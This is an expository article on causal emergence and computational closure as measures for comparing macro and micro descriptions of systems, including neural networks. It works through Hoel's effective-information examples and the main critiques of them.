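# Causal emergence and computational closure as tests of high-level descriptions of neural networks

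## Levels of description and the information measures used to compare them

Causal emergence and computational closure are mathematical properties that a simplified description of a system can have relative to the fully detailed one. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel says a system shows causal emergence when its causes and effects are more tightly linked in the simplified description than in the detailed one. Others use the term for a collective variable that predicts more than the system's parts do individually. Computational closure holds when the smallest model that predicts the simplified process is itself a simplification of the smallest model that predicts the full one.

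Causal emergence and computational closure belong to a much older discussion of emergence. In *Emergence*, a review that covers fields from physics to computer science, McKenzie (2025) describes nature as a stack of levels. Each level has its own entities and concepts and some autonomy, so scientists can often describe what happens within it without mentioning the others. McKenzie also asks whether a full understanding of one level would explain everything on the next.

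Artificial neural networks are programs built from many simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights. An engineer can read every weight and record the activity of every unit, so a complete description of the lowest level is available. Even so, *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites deep learning as a dramatic case where a full account of the components may not help anyone find the higher levels. If a coarser description is better than the complete one, it must be for some reason other than containing more information, since anyone who has the complete description can work out the coarser one from it.

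### States, groups and transitions

A microstate is the complete state of a system, such as the activity of every unit in a network at one moment. A coarse-graining is a function f that assigns a macrostate Z = f(X) to every microstate X. Many microstates can share a macrostate, but each microstate has exactly one, so the microstate determines the macrostate. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience.

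For a system with finitely many states, the transition matrix lists the probability of each next state given each present state. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, and Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, both use this small one:

| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
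| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A system in state 1, 2 or 3 moves at random among those three states, and a system in state 4 stays there. Grouping the first three states into one macrostate and keeping state 4 as another gives a macro transition matrix of only ones and zeros, because each macrostate leads to itself with certainty.

A worse grouping is {1, 2} against {3, 4}. From either state in {1, 2}, the system returns to {1, 2} with probability 2/3. From {3, 4}, the probability of moving to {1, 2} is 2/3 if the system is in state 3 and 0 if it is in state 4, so the macro matrix has no defined entry for this transition until the two states are weighted. Hoel's convention is to weight them equally, which gives 1/3. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) states the same rule formally, setting a macrostate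 by drawing uniformly from the microstates inside it. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that macro variables of this sort make interventions significantly ambiguous, because "set the system to {3, 4}" does not specify whether to set it to state 3 or state 4, which have quite different effects.

### Entropy and mutual information

The measures in this field nearly all come from information theory, which counts information in bits. As Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, sets it out, learning that an event of probability p has happened yields log₂(1/p) bits, so rare events are more informative than common ones. The entropy of a variable is the average of that quantity over its possible values:

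H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once X is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing X makes:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose a system has two states and switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step. If both states are equally likely now, they are equally likely at the next step, so the entropy of the next state, H(Y), is 1 bit. Knowing the present state leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next one. The present state therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the next state.

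Suppose instead that the system starts in one of its two states only a tenth of the time. The probability of being in that state at the next step is then 0.18, H(Y) falls to 0.68 bits, and the mutual information drops to about 0.21 bits, even though the flipping rule has not changed. Without outside influence, the system would spend half its time in each state, so the lower figure describes a system that something outside keeps returning to the same state. Mutual information therefore depends on both the mechanism and how often each state occurs.

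### Observing a state and setting it

Mutual information in recorded data does not by itself show what causes what. For example, a unit C might switch on and off at random, driving unit A one step later and unit B two steps later. In a recording, A's present state would predict B's next state perfectly, giving one bit of mutual information. But if an experimenter set A, B would still follow C, and A's state would carry no information about B's next state. Judea Pearl, whose work on causal models underlies much of this literature, writes do(x) for setting a variable to x, as opposed to observing that value.

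When X is the complete state of a system and nothing outside it affects the next step, this kind of confounding cannot arise. The probability of each next state is the same whether the experimenter observes the present state or imposes it. The experimenter must still choose how often to impose each state, and Hoel calls the chosen probabilities the intervention distribution. Yuan and colleagues point out that Pearl's "do" operator normally assigns one specific value, whereas the causal emergence literature applies it to a distribution of values. They add that no physical intervention is needed, because the effect of the "do" can be calculated from the transition matrix.

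The choice of input distribution considerably affects the measured information. On his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel describes a light switch that turns a bulb on 80% of the time when up and never when down. If an experimenter sets the switch up or down with equal probability, the mutual information between switch and bulb is 0.61 bits. If the switch is up in only a tenth of the trials, the same wiring gives 0.33 bits.

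Yuan and colleagues argue that a uniform distribution over states makes the result depend only on the transition matrix, not on the inputs the system happened to receive. For example, suppose a unit copies its own state forward and has been at 1 throughout the observation period. Its observed mutual information is zero, although its present state fully determines its next one. Setting the unit to 0 and 1 equally often raises the mutual information to one bit. However, a uniform distribution may include many states that the system never enters in ordinary use.

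It helps to keep this choice separate from the choice of macrostates. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) makes the separation explicit for Hoel's theory, where the grouping acts on ordinary distributions over states and interventions are used only to score the result.

### What a coarse-graining cannot do

One theorem constrains everything that follows. If Z is a function of X, and Y is any later outcome, then under one and the same distribution

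I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

This is a special case of the data processing inequality. A summary of the present cannot carry more information about a later outcome than the present itself does. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a two-line proof. Anyone who knows X can compute Z, so adding Z to X does not change the uncertainty about Y: H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,Z). Removing X cannot reduce that uncertainty, so H(Y|Z) ≥ H(Y|X).

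When all four microstates of the four-state system are equally likely, the present microstate carries 0.81 bits about the next one. The grouping {1, 2, 3} against {4} also carries 0.81 bits, because the distinctions it discards don't help predict the next microstate. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The grouping {1, 2} against {3, 4} carries only 0.31 bits.

So a macro description can score as high as the micro description but never higher, as long as the distribution and the outcome are the same for both. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this argument against Hoel in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. If a macro level does score higher, the distribution or the outcome must differ between the two levels, and it helps to check which.

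### Three questions

Some of the confusion in this field comes from a shared vocabulary for different questions.

Hoel asks whether causal relations are stronger at the macro level, and he insists that this question is not about prediction. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The positions and speeds of all the particles in the room would predict the reading, but they are a poor answer to what caused it, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading, while the reading required that temperature. Hoel's original score, effective information, is the mutual information between the present and next state when the present state is set uniformly at random. Each level gets its own uniform distribution, so the data processing inequality does not settle in advance which level scores higher.

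Another test is whether the whole predicts more than each component does on its own, rather than more than the complete microstate does. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, illustrate this with parity, which is whether the number of active units is even or odd. Suppose two on-off units start in a random state, and their next state is a random one with the same parity nine times in ten and with the opposite parity otherwise. Parity then behaves like the two-state system described earlier, and it carries 0.53 bits about its own next value. Neither unit alone carries any of this information, because its state is independent of the pair's parity. The two units together carry the same 0.53 bits as parity does, so the theorem still holds. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that claims of emergence in AI systems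 ought to pass tests of this kind, which look for predictive information that no single component supplies.

The answer depends on what counts as a part. If we describe the same pair by two other variables, its parity and the state of the first unit, a single part carries all 0.53 bits. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that emergence in their sense is always relative to a given division of the system.

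A macro level is closed if micro detail does not improve predictions of the macro variable's own future. The model case in *Software in the natural world* is a script that computes c = a + b, where the value of c depends on a and b and not on what the electrons in the transistors are doing. Micro detail does not improve the prediction when the states are grouped as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. When they are grouped as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the present macrostate carries 0.08 bits about the next macrostate, while the microstate carries 0.31. A long record of macrostates would make up the difference, because a single visit to {1, 2} rules out state 4 for good. It therefore matters whether a definition of closure allows predictions from the macro variable's whole past or only from its latest value.

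A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. For example, a coarse-graining that puts every microstate in a single group is perfectly closed, because predicting a constant requires no micro detail, but it carries zero bits of information.

### Parts, wholes and time in a neural network

To compute any of these quantities for a neural network, a researcher must first choose the parts, the macro variable and what counts as one time step. These choices differ across published studies.

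The obvious parts to choose are single units. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) takes the neurons of a reservoir (a recurrent network, usually with fixed random connections) as the micro level and a representation learned from them as the macro variable. *Invariance before structure* (2026) also compares individual units with the learned representation, and it treats compressing a network's states separately from compressing its parameters. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a study of agents trained by reward, uses much larger parts. Its method cuts the graph of units in two, averages the activity within each half, and compares the two averages with the whole. Given how the parity example behaved under a change of variables, we have no reason to expect these choices to give the same results.

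Activations are also continuous numbers, so a finite transition matrix requires sorting them into bins. Even with on-off units, the matrix quickly becomes too large to use, since thirty units have more than a billion joint states. Many studies instead assume that activity follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The mutual information between two variables with correlation ρ is then −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). This takes little computation but captures only linear relations, so it can miss a dependence like parity, where the individual correlations are zero.

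Time steps are harder to define, except in a recurrent network, which applies the same rule to its own state at every step, much as a transition matrix does. Even there, the analyst must treat the inputs as either part of the state or part of the noise.

Time steps can be defined in two ways for transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. One way is to treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a step. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) samples activations this way and notes that a generated text yields only hundreds of samples, few by the standards of brain recordings. A transformer also uses earlier tokens when it processes a new one, so the activations at one token do not determine those at the next. A complete microstate would have to include the stored context.

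A time step can also be one layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) treats the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, as a system that evolves from layer to layer. Each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step and no single transition matrix covers the whole pass. The stream's values at neighbouring layers are also strongly correlated. Some of that correlation must come from the design, because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it. High mutual information between layers is therefore less impressive than it looks.

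One could also treat a network's weights as the state and each training update as a step. The weights are part of the rule when the network runs, but training changes them. Most studies that follow emergence "during training" don't take this approach. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning*, for example, computes its whole-against-parts score from one reservoir step to the next and repeats the calculation at each epoch (one pass through the training data). The resulting curve is plotted against epochs, but each point measures prediction over a single reservoir step.

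## Effective information and the claim that a macro level can have more causal power

Effective information began as a measure of how strongly one part of a brain affects another. In *Measuring information integration*, Tononi and Sporns (2003) split a set of connected elements into two halves, A and B. They fed random noise into every connection leaving A and measured how varied B's states became. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) defines effective information as the mutual information between A and B when A has maximum entropy. The noise replaces A's own activity, so B cannot influence A, and any information they share must come from A's effect on B.

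Tononi wanted the measure for a theory that ties consciousness to how much information crosses a system's weakest division. A camera sensor with a million photodiodes has an enormous number of possible states, but its score is zero because changing half of the photodiodes does nothing to the other half. He also suspected that the score would depend on what counts as an element. Groups of neurons that fire together might affect the rest of the brain more than single neurons do, which would give groups a higher score even though there are fewer of them.

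Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi turned that suspicion into a general theory in 2013, in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, which Hoel (2016), in *Brain Organization and Information Integration*, reprints as a chapter. They dropped the division into halves and measured the effect of a whole system on its own next state, first at the micro level and then at macro levels. Causal emergence is the difference:

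CE = EI(macro) − EI(micro)

A positive value for some macro level means causal emergence. If the value is negative for every macro level, the three authors call the result causal reduction, and the micro level is the right one for causal analysis.

### How the score works

Take a system with n states and set it to each of them with probability 1/n. Averaging the rows of the transition matrix gives E, the overall distribution of next states. If Pᵢ is the row for state i, then

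EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(Pᵢ ‖ E), where D(Pᵢ ‖ E) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂(Pᵢⱼ / Eⱼ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Here it measures how much the distribution over next states changes when the system is set to state i rather than to a state picked at random. Its average over all states is the mutual information between the present and next states under uniform interventions, which equals H(E) minus the average entropy of the rows.

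A system can therefore lose effective information in two ways, and Hoel and his co-authors give each a coefficient between 0 and 1:

determinism = 1 − (average row entropy) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism falls when the next state is uncertain, and degeneracy rises when the system's transitions concentrate on a few next states, which makes it hard to infer the previous state from the next one. Hoel calls the determinism coefficient minus the degeneracy coefficient effectiveness. It reaches 1 only if every state leads with certainty to a different next state. *Emergence as the conversion of information* gives both terms in bits instead of fractions, which removes the factor log₂ n from the formula.

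That factor makes the score depend on size. A light switch that controls its bulb perfectly has an EI of 1 bit, and a perfect dial with 256 positions has 8 bits. A macro description has fewer states than the micro one, so it has a higher EI only if its effectiveness rises by enough to compensate, which often doesn't happen. In one of the 2013 examples, a circuit computes "exactly one of these two inputs is on" from nine simpler logic gates. It scores 7.43 bits at the level of the gates and 2 bits at the level of the whole function. A macro level with m states can score at most log₂ m, which rules out many candidates without further calculation.

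### Building a macro level and searching for the best one

Under the equal-weighting rule from the previous section, the probability of moving from macrostate A to macrostate B is

P(B | A) = (1/|A|) Σ P(j | i), summed over every i in A and every j in B

The macro EI then comes from the same formula as before, with each macrostate set equally often.

In principle, one can find the best grouping by trying them all and keeping the one with the highest EI. But the number of groupings grows very fast. Four states allow 15 groupings, eight allow 4,140, and the sixteen joint states of four on-off units allow more than ten billion. The 2013 paper permits far fewer, because a macrostate may not depend on which unit inside a group is in which state. For two units, this allows the grouping {00, 01, 10} and {11} but excludes {00, 01} and {10, 11}, which just keeps the state of the first unit. Under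 these rules, four units need 180 evaluations of EI, though Hoel and his co-authors concede that an exhaustive search is still infeasible for large systems. Yuan and colleagues describe attempts to train neural networks to find good groupings instead.

The search selects groupings only for high EI. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* points out that this objective ignores closure, so the search can select a grouping whose macro level can't be predicted from its own states alone.

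Researchers can group time steps as well as states. In another example from the 2013 paper, two units respond to bursts of activity that last two steps. The system's EI is 0.16 bits when measured over one step and 1.38 bits over two. If each pair of steps is grouped into a single macro step, in which a unit either bursts or doesn't, EI reaches the maximum of 2 bits. Most of the increase comes from measuring over two steps instead of one, and the 2013 paper counts only the 0.62 bits gained by grouping as causal emergence.

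### A gain from removing noise

Hoel's simplest example is a system with eight states. If the system is in any of the first seven, it moves to one of those seven at random, and if it is in the eighth, it stays there.

Setting all eight states equally often makes all eight next states equally likely, so H(E) is 3 bits and degeneracy is zero. Each of the first seven rows has an entropy of log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, and the eighth has none, so the average is 2.46 bits. The micro EI is therefore 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits, and determinism is only 0.18. The effect of setting the system to the eighth state is 3 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for each of the other states.

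If we now group the first seven states into one macrostate and keep the eighth as the other, each macrostate leads to itself with certainty, so effectiveness is 1 and EI is 1 bit. Causal emergence is 0.46 bits. In the 2013 paper's accounting, the smaller number of states lowers EI by 0.36 bits and the higher effectiveness raises it by 0.82 bits.

The seven states do not have to behave identically. Hoel also gives a version in which each has its own transition probabilities but none ever leads to the eighth. The micro EI rises to 0.81 bits, because the next state now depends somewhat on which of the seven the system is in, but the same grouping still has a higher EI, at 1 bit. Enlarging the random group widens the gap. With 99 states moving at random among themselves and one staying put, the micro EI is 0.08 bits and the macro EI is still 1 bit.

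### A gain from removing degeneracy

Hoel's second example involves no randomness. Of four states, the first three all lead to state 1, and the fourth leads to itself. Two on-off units behave this way if each is on at the next step exactly when both are on at the current step. Then 00, 01 and 10 all lead to 00, and 11 leads to 11.

Every row of the transition matrix has zero entropy, so determinism is 1. But three quarters of the interventions end in state 1 and a quarter in state 4, so H(E) is 0.81 bits out of a possible 2. Degeneracy is 0.59, and the micro EI is 0.81 bits. Grouping the first three states again gives two macrostates that each lead to themselves, so the macro EI is 1 bit and causal emergence is 0.19 bits.

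This system is small enough to check all fifteen groupings. Four of them score higher than the micro level. The best is {1, 2, 3} against {4}, and the other three, which merge only two of the first three states, score 0.92 bits each. The five groupings that put states 1 and 4 together score zero, because the system then always ends up in the same macrostate.

| System | States | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI (bits) |
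|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random case, micro | 8 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Random case, grouped | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deterministic case, micro | 4 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Deterministic case, grouped | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The word "degeneracy" can be misleading here. In the random case, seven states have exactly the same effects, but the coefficient is zero because the next states are evenly spread overall. The formula counts this overlap as noise. EI doesn't separate losses due to noise and degeneracy either, since the noisy four-state system from the previous section also has an EI of 0.81 bits.

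Larger systems can gain from both sources. In the 2013 paper, pairing the units of a noisy four-unit network raises its EI from 1.15 to 1.55 bits, and 91% of the gain in effectiveness comes from reduced noise. Another network has six deterministic units, each of which turns on only if both its inputs are on. Its EI is 2.43 bits out of a possible 6, and grouping the units into three pairs raises it to 3 bits, entirely by removing degeneracy.

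Most trained networks are deterministic, like the six units, because the complete state of one layer and the fixed weights produce exactly one state of the next. Their determinism is already 1, and grouping states cannot raise it, so a macro level can gain only by removing degeneracy. The EI of a deterministic system is the entropy of its next states under uniform interventions. If no two states lead to the same next state, the micro level already has the maximum EI.

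Neural networks do merge states, however. A common type of unit outputs zero for every negative input, and a classifier maps many images to one label. An untrained network with such units also merges states, so a positive CE in a deterministic network would not by itself be evidence that the network had learned anything.

Noise can still enter through the analysis. If a researcher sorts activations into bins, two activations in the same bin may lead to different bins at the next step, so the "micro" matrix contains randomness that the network does not. A macro level may score well by removing that randomness. Inputs that the researcher leaves out of the state and treats as noise can have the same effect.

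### Macro levels as codes

Where does the extra information come from, if the macro description only discards detail? Hoel's answer draws on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy channel turns each input symbol into an output symbol with certain probabilities. Its capacity is the highest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution allows:

C = max I(X;Y), over all choices of p(x)

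Shannon proved that a suitable code can send information at rates up to this capacity with as few errors as one likes. A transition matrix has the same mathematical form as a channel, with interventions as inputs and effects as outputs. Hoel proposes that a macro level works as a code.

He illustrates it with the four-state system from the previous section. If each state stands for a different two-bit message, the sender puts in 2 bits per step, but noise destroys 1.19 of them. If states 1, 2 and 3 all stand for "0" and state 4 stands for "1", the sender puts in only 1 bit per step, but it always arrives intact. Hoel sends a twelve-bit message in six steps with the first code, with a very high chance of errors, and in twelve steps with the second, with no errors. No other code does better than the second, because the channel's capacity is one bit per step.

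*Engineering Emergence* (2025) traces the error correction to multiple realizability: many microstates can realize the same macrostate, so random movement among them leaves the macrostate unchanged. Macro levels should therefore gain the most causal power where the micro level is noisy or degenerate. *Consilience in Causation*, by Comolatti and Hoel, reports this pattern across a range of other measures of causation.

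Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI it can reach under any permitted macro description. Causal capacity cannot exceed the channel capacity, but it comes closer as the modeller gets more options. Hoel lets the modeller leave states out as well as group them. In another of his eight-state systems, six states lead to any of the eight at random, and the other two each lead only to themselves. The full system has an EI of 0.63 bits, and a model that includes only the two stable states has 1 bit.

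Each of these moves changes how often the experimenter sets each microstate. In the first worked example, the experimenter sets the eighth state in one trial out of eight in the micro analysis and in half the trials in the macro analysis. Critics therefore attribute the gain to the choice of interventions and not to the system. Hoel himself says that macro interventions "warp" the intervention distribution. It also follows that some systems cannot show causal emergence, because uniform interventions already reach capacity. This is true whenever every row of the matrix contains the same probabilities in some order and all the columns have equal sums, as in the two-state system that switches with probability 0.1.

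The analogy with error correction fits the random case better than the deterministic one. Shannon's codes handle noise by spreading a message over many uses of the channel, while a coarse-graining relabels the states at a single step. When three states all lead to state 1, there is no noise to correct. The receiver cannot tell which of the three the sender chose, and a sender who used only states 1 and 4 would get 1 bit through without grouping any states. For a deterministic network, "error correction" therefore means ignoring distinctions that the next step erases.

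### What Hoel concludes about reduction

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that higher levels add no causal power, because micro causes already account for every effect. Adding macro causes would count the same causation twice.

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi accept that the micro level fixes the macro level and that causation should not be counted twice. They argue that if EI peaks at a macro level, causation occurs at that level, so avoiding double counting means excluding the micro causes rather than the macro ones. They say the macro level then "supersedes" the micro one.

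In 2017 Hoel described the theory as a challenge to the assumption that the most detailed causal model is always the most informative. He told Quanta Magazine (*A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, 2017) that causal emergence is "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real", rather than a rough summary of what the atoms do. But he does not claim that macro levels obey new laws or act on the micro parts, and he distinguishes his theory from "top-down causation", a term he thinks conflates several different things.

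The arithmetic establishes supersession only if EI is the right measure of causal work and only one level can do that work. Someone who doubts the first assumption can accept every number above and still hold that a macro model is just a convenient summary with well-chosen categories. *Quantifying emergent complexity* bears on the second assumption because it belongs to Hoel's later revision of the theory, which measures how much each of many scales contributes.

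Hoel also considers the objection that if every microstate of the physical world has exactly one possible cause and one possible effect, effectiveness at the bottom level is already 1, so causal emergence relative to that level is impossible. He regards it as an open question whether physics is like this. Even if it is, he replies, the theory would still help scientists choose a scale, because they almost always study systems that are exposed to outside noise or whose lowest level they cannot observe. Someone who studies a neural network can avoid the question by taking the units as the micro level, since they can check directly from the weights whether different states of those units lead to the same next state.

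## Whether the gain comes from the system or from the choice of interventions

The eight-state system has an EI of 0.54 bits at the micro level and 1 bit when its seven random states are grouped into one macrostate. The main objection to treating this difference as extra causal power is that the two values come from different experiments.

To measure the macro EI, an experimenter sets each of the two macrostates in half the trials. The isolated state therefore comes up in half the trials and each of the other seven in one trial out of fourteen, whereas in the micro experiment all eight come up equally often. That difference alone can change the EI. If both levels use the same trials, the macro EI cannot exceed the micro EI, because by the data processing inequality, grouping the present or next states cannot increase the mutual information between them.

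The dispute is over whether it matters that grouping changes the interventions. Hoel accepts that they change, and in the published version of his 2016 paper he calls this "critical for causal emergence".

### Scoring both levels on the same trials

Suppose the experimenter runs the macro trials on the eight-state system but records the exact microstates. The next state is the isolated one with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/14, so its entropy is 2.40 bits. Half the trials start in the random group and leave log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits of uncertainty about the next state, while the other half leave none, so the average is 1.40 bits. The micro level's score is the difference, exactly 1 bit.

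In the deterministic four-state system, the first three states all lead to state 1. The macro trials set the system to each of those three states with probability 1/6 and to state 4 with probability 1/2. The system then ends up in state 1 or state 4 with equal probability, and because its transitions are deterministic, the micro level again scores exactly 1 bit.

We can also match the trials in the other direction, by setting each microstate equally often and recording only the macrostates. The macro scores then fall to the same values as the micro scores.

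| System | Trials | Micro score (bits) | Macro score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states, random | Microstates equally often | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Eight states, random | Macrostates equally often | 1 | 1 |
| Four states, deterministic | Microstates equally often | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Four states, deterministic | Macrostates equally often | 1 | 1 |

Hoel calculates causal emergence by comparing the micro score from one row with the macro score from the next. Within each row, the two scores are equal.

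The levels tie here because these groupings discard nothing that helps predict the next state. In Hoel's other eight-state example, the seven states have different transition probabilities, and the micro level scores higher. It has 1.15 bits against the macro level's 1 when the macrostates are equally frequent, and 0.81 against 0.54 when the microstates are. EI is nevertheless 0.19 bits higher at the macro level.

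### Aaronson and Dewhurst

Aaronson made this objection in 2017, using a deterministic eight-state system in which the first seven states all lead to state 1. He called the whole effect a "normalization issue". In his view, a fair comparison must derive the macro distribution from the micro one, which makes the gain disappear. He accepts that higher-level causes exist, but he rejects the idea that they are a problem for reductionism. His example is that he scratched his nose because it itched, and his nose is also made of particles obeying physical laws.

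Hoel partly anticipated this in his paper, suggesting that nature may also "intervene" on systems with regular frequencies, some of which might be uniform over macrostates. Aaronson replies that unknown interventions could produce many other distributions too. Yuan and colleagues also report the concern that there is no empirical basis for preferring a uniform distribution. Researchers can check whether a trained neural network's macrostates are uniformly distributed by running it on ordinary data and counting how often each proposed macrostate occurs.

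In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) questions what EI measures. Dewhurst places Hoel's theory in the interventionist tradition, which ties causation to what would change if someone intervened. Dewhurst thinks this tradition is mainly about how scientists explain things, so a higher EI may show a better causal explanation without showing any new causal power.

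Dewhurst sees a further difficulty, even if EI does measure causal power. Every macro intervention is also a micro intervention, so any macro-level causal process has a micro-level one running alongside it. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it changes several candidate causes at once, so that its result can't be credited to any one of them. Dewhurst argues that if the macro level gained causal power, there should be a matching change at the micro level, which has undergone the same intervention. There is such a change in the calculation above, where the micro score also rises to 1 bit.

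Dewhurst still thinks the theory is useful. He compares causally emergent macro levels to Daniel Dennett's "real patterns", regularities that a coarse description captures more efficiently than a complete one. On this reading, EI helps identify the most informative description, but switching to that description changes nothing about the system. Dewhurst allows that higher-level causation might consist only of such patterns of information, if that is all causation is.

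### Hoel's defence of separate interventions

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel answers Aaronson, arguing mainly that an intervention is defined at a particular level of description. A randomized trial of a cancer treatment randomizes patients across treatments, which is not the same as randomizing over the microstates that make up each treatment. If macro interventions had to follow from uniform micro ones, anyone measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would first need to know how many atoms are involved in "up" and "down".

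This is a good reason not to derive the macro trials from the micro ones. But it doesn't affect the comparison in the other direction, where the experimenter sets the switch up and down equally often, as Hoel wants, and someone else records the exact microstates. That record contains at least as much information about the outcome as the record of switch positions. Hoel objects that this treats the micro level as if it were a macro level. Perhaps it does, but the comparison still shows that a complete description of the macro trials would include everything they reveal about the outcome.

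Hoel's own method also depends on counting microstates. His rule gives each microstate in a group equal weight, so when the members have different effects, the macro transition probabilities depend on how many members of each kind there are. The counts make no difference only if, for each macrostate, all members of a group are equally likely to lead to it.

Hoel's second argument concerns macro models that leave out part of the system. Suppose a system has elements A, B, C and D, and the macro model omits D. He says that matching the interventions would mean omitting D from the micro model too, so that it would no longer be a micro model. However, the experimenter can keep D in the micro model and use only trials in which D stays at its background value. Similarly, in his eight-state system with only two stable states, if the experimenter sets the full system to each stable state in half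 the trials, the full model scores 1 bit, the same as the reduced one.

Hoel also points out that EI requires a uniform distribution by definition, so Aaronson is proposing a different measure. That is true, but it leaves open why EI should be the measure of causal power. Hoel considers this a much better criticism than Aaronson's, and admits that nobody has proved EI to be uniquely suited to measuring causal power.

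A journal referee for *Causal Emergence*, the critique by Eberhardt and Lee, agreed that the gain arises only because the micro and macro interventions are incompatible, but saw nothing wrong with choosing them that way. The referee thought this choice restricts the theory to questions about a mechanism considered in isolation, and that other measures are better suited to a system's actual activity.

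### Macro interventions with no single effect

Eberhardt and Lee's objection that macro interventions can be ambiguous is separate and would remain even if everyone accepted uniform interventions. *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* illustrates this ambiguity with Spirtes and Scheines's example of total cholesterol. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Different mixtures can give the same total, so the effect of setting total cholesterol to a medium level depends on the mixture.

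*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) works through a three-state example from Eberhardt and Lee's paper:

| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The effective information (EI) of the micro level is 0.66 bits. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises it to 0.68, which counts as slight causal emergence under Hoel's method. But the macro model gives a probability of 0.15 for moving from the group to state 3, when the actual probability is 0.1 if the experimenter sets the system to state 1 and 0.2 if they set it to state 2. The gain also disappears when both levels are scored on the same trials. If the macrostates come up equally often in those trials, the micro level scores 0.74 bits and the macro level scores 0.68.

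Another referee explained why this kind of averaging is worse than most. Causal models can handle patients who respond differently to the same treatment, but here the differences lie in the cause itself, so learning how someone carried out the intervention changes what we should expect to happen. The first referee was less worried, arguing that mixing states with opposing effects should lower the score, so the search should avoid it. The three-state example shows that this safeguard is only partial, because the search accepts a mixed group whenever the benefit of grouping outweighs the bits lost by mixing.

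Eberhardt and Lee also object that the order of operations matters. Running the micro system for two steps and then grouping the states can give a different result from grouping the states first and running the macro model for two steps. In the three-state system, the probability of still being in the group after two steps is 0.725 by the first method and 0.7225 by the second, so the error is small. It can be much larger for other groupings. If we group the noisy four-state system from the first section as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the probability of being in {1, 2} two steps after starting there is 0.67 by the first method and 0.56 by the second, although a search for high EI would never select this grouping.

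*Causal Emergence* traces both problems to Hoel's averaging steps and to a uniform distribution that is "extraneous to the system". According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, some later researchers have tried to repair the search by requiring macrostates to predict microstates to a set accuracy as well as having the highest EI. Such requirements can exclude badly mixed groups, but they don't answer Aaronson's objection, because both systems in the matched-trial table have unambiguous macrostates and their gains come entirely from the change of trials.

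### Does the result hold for other measures of causation?

One response to doubts about EI is to check whether other measures agree with it. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, examined over a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Several turned out to be identical. Nearly all combine sufficiency, which is the probability of the effect given the cause, with necessity, which is one minus the probability of the effect given some other cause.

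Their main test system has sixteen microstates in two groups of eight. From any state, the system moves to a state in the other group, and the researchers vary how random and how concentrated those moves are. At the macro level, the system alternates between the two groups.

Comolatti and Hoel also tried three intervention distributions. The first weights each state by how often the system visits it when left alone. They dislike this choice because a light switch's causal power would then depend on how often people use it. The second is uniform, which they say can give absurd weight to remote possibilities. If a friend forgets to water a plant, a uniform distribution gives the Queen of England watering it the same weight as the friend watering it. They prefer the third, which considers only states similar to the actual one.

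All the measures showed causal emergence in some conditions. Comolatti and Hoel name one exception, average EI under the system's own frequencies, and note that Aaronson's criticism predicts it. Average EI under the uniform distribution should be an exception too. The two groups are the same size, so setting all sixteen microstates equally often also sets the two macrostates equally often. The trials at the two scales therefore already match, and the data processing inequality rules out a gain.

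The mismatch returns with the third distribution. Comolatti and Hoel label each microstate with four binary digits, and the first digit determines its group. If "similar" means differing in at most one digit, each state has five similar states, counting itself, and four of them are in its own group. The macro analysis still gives the two groups equal weight.

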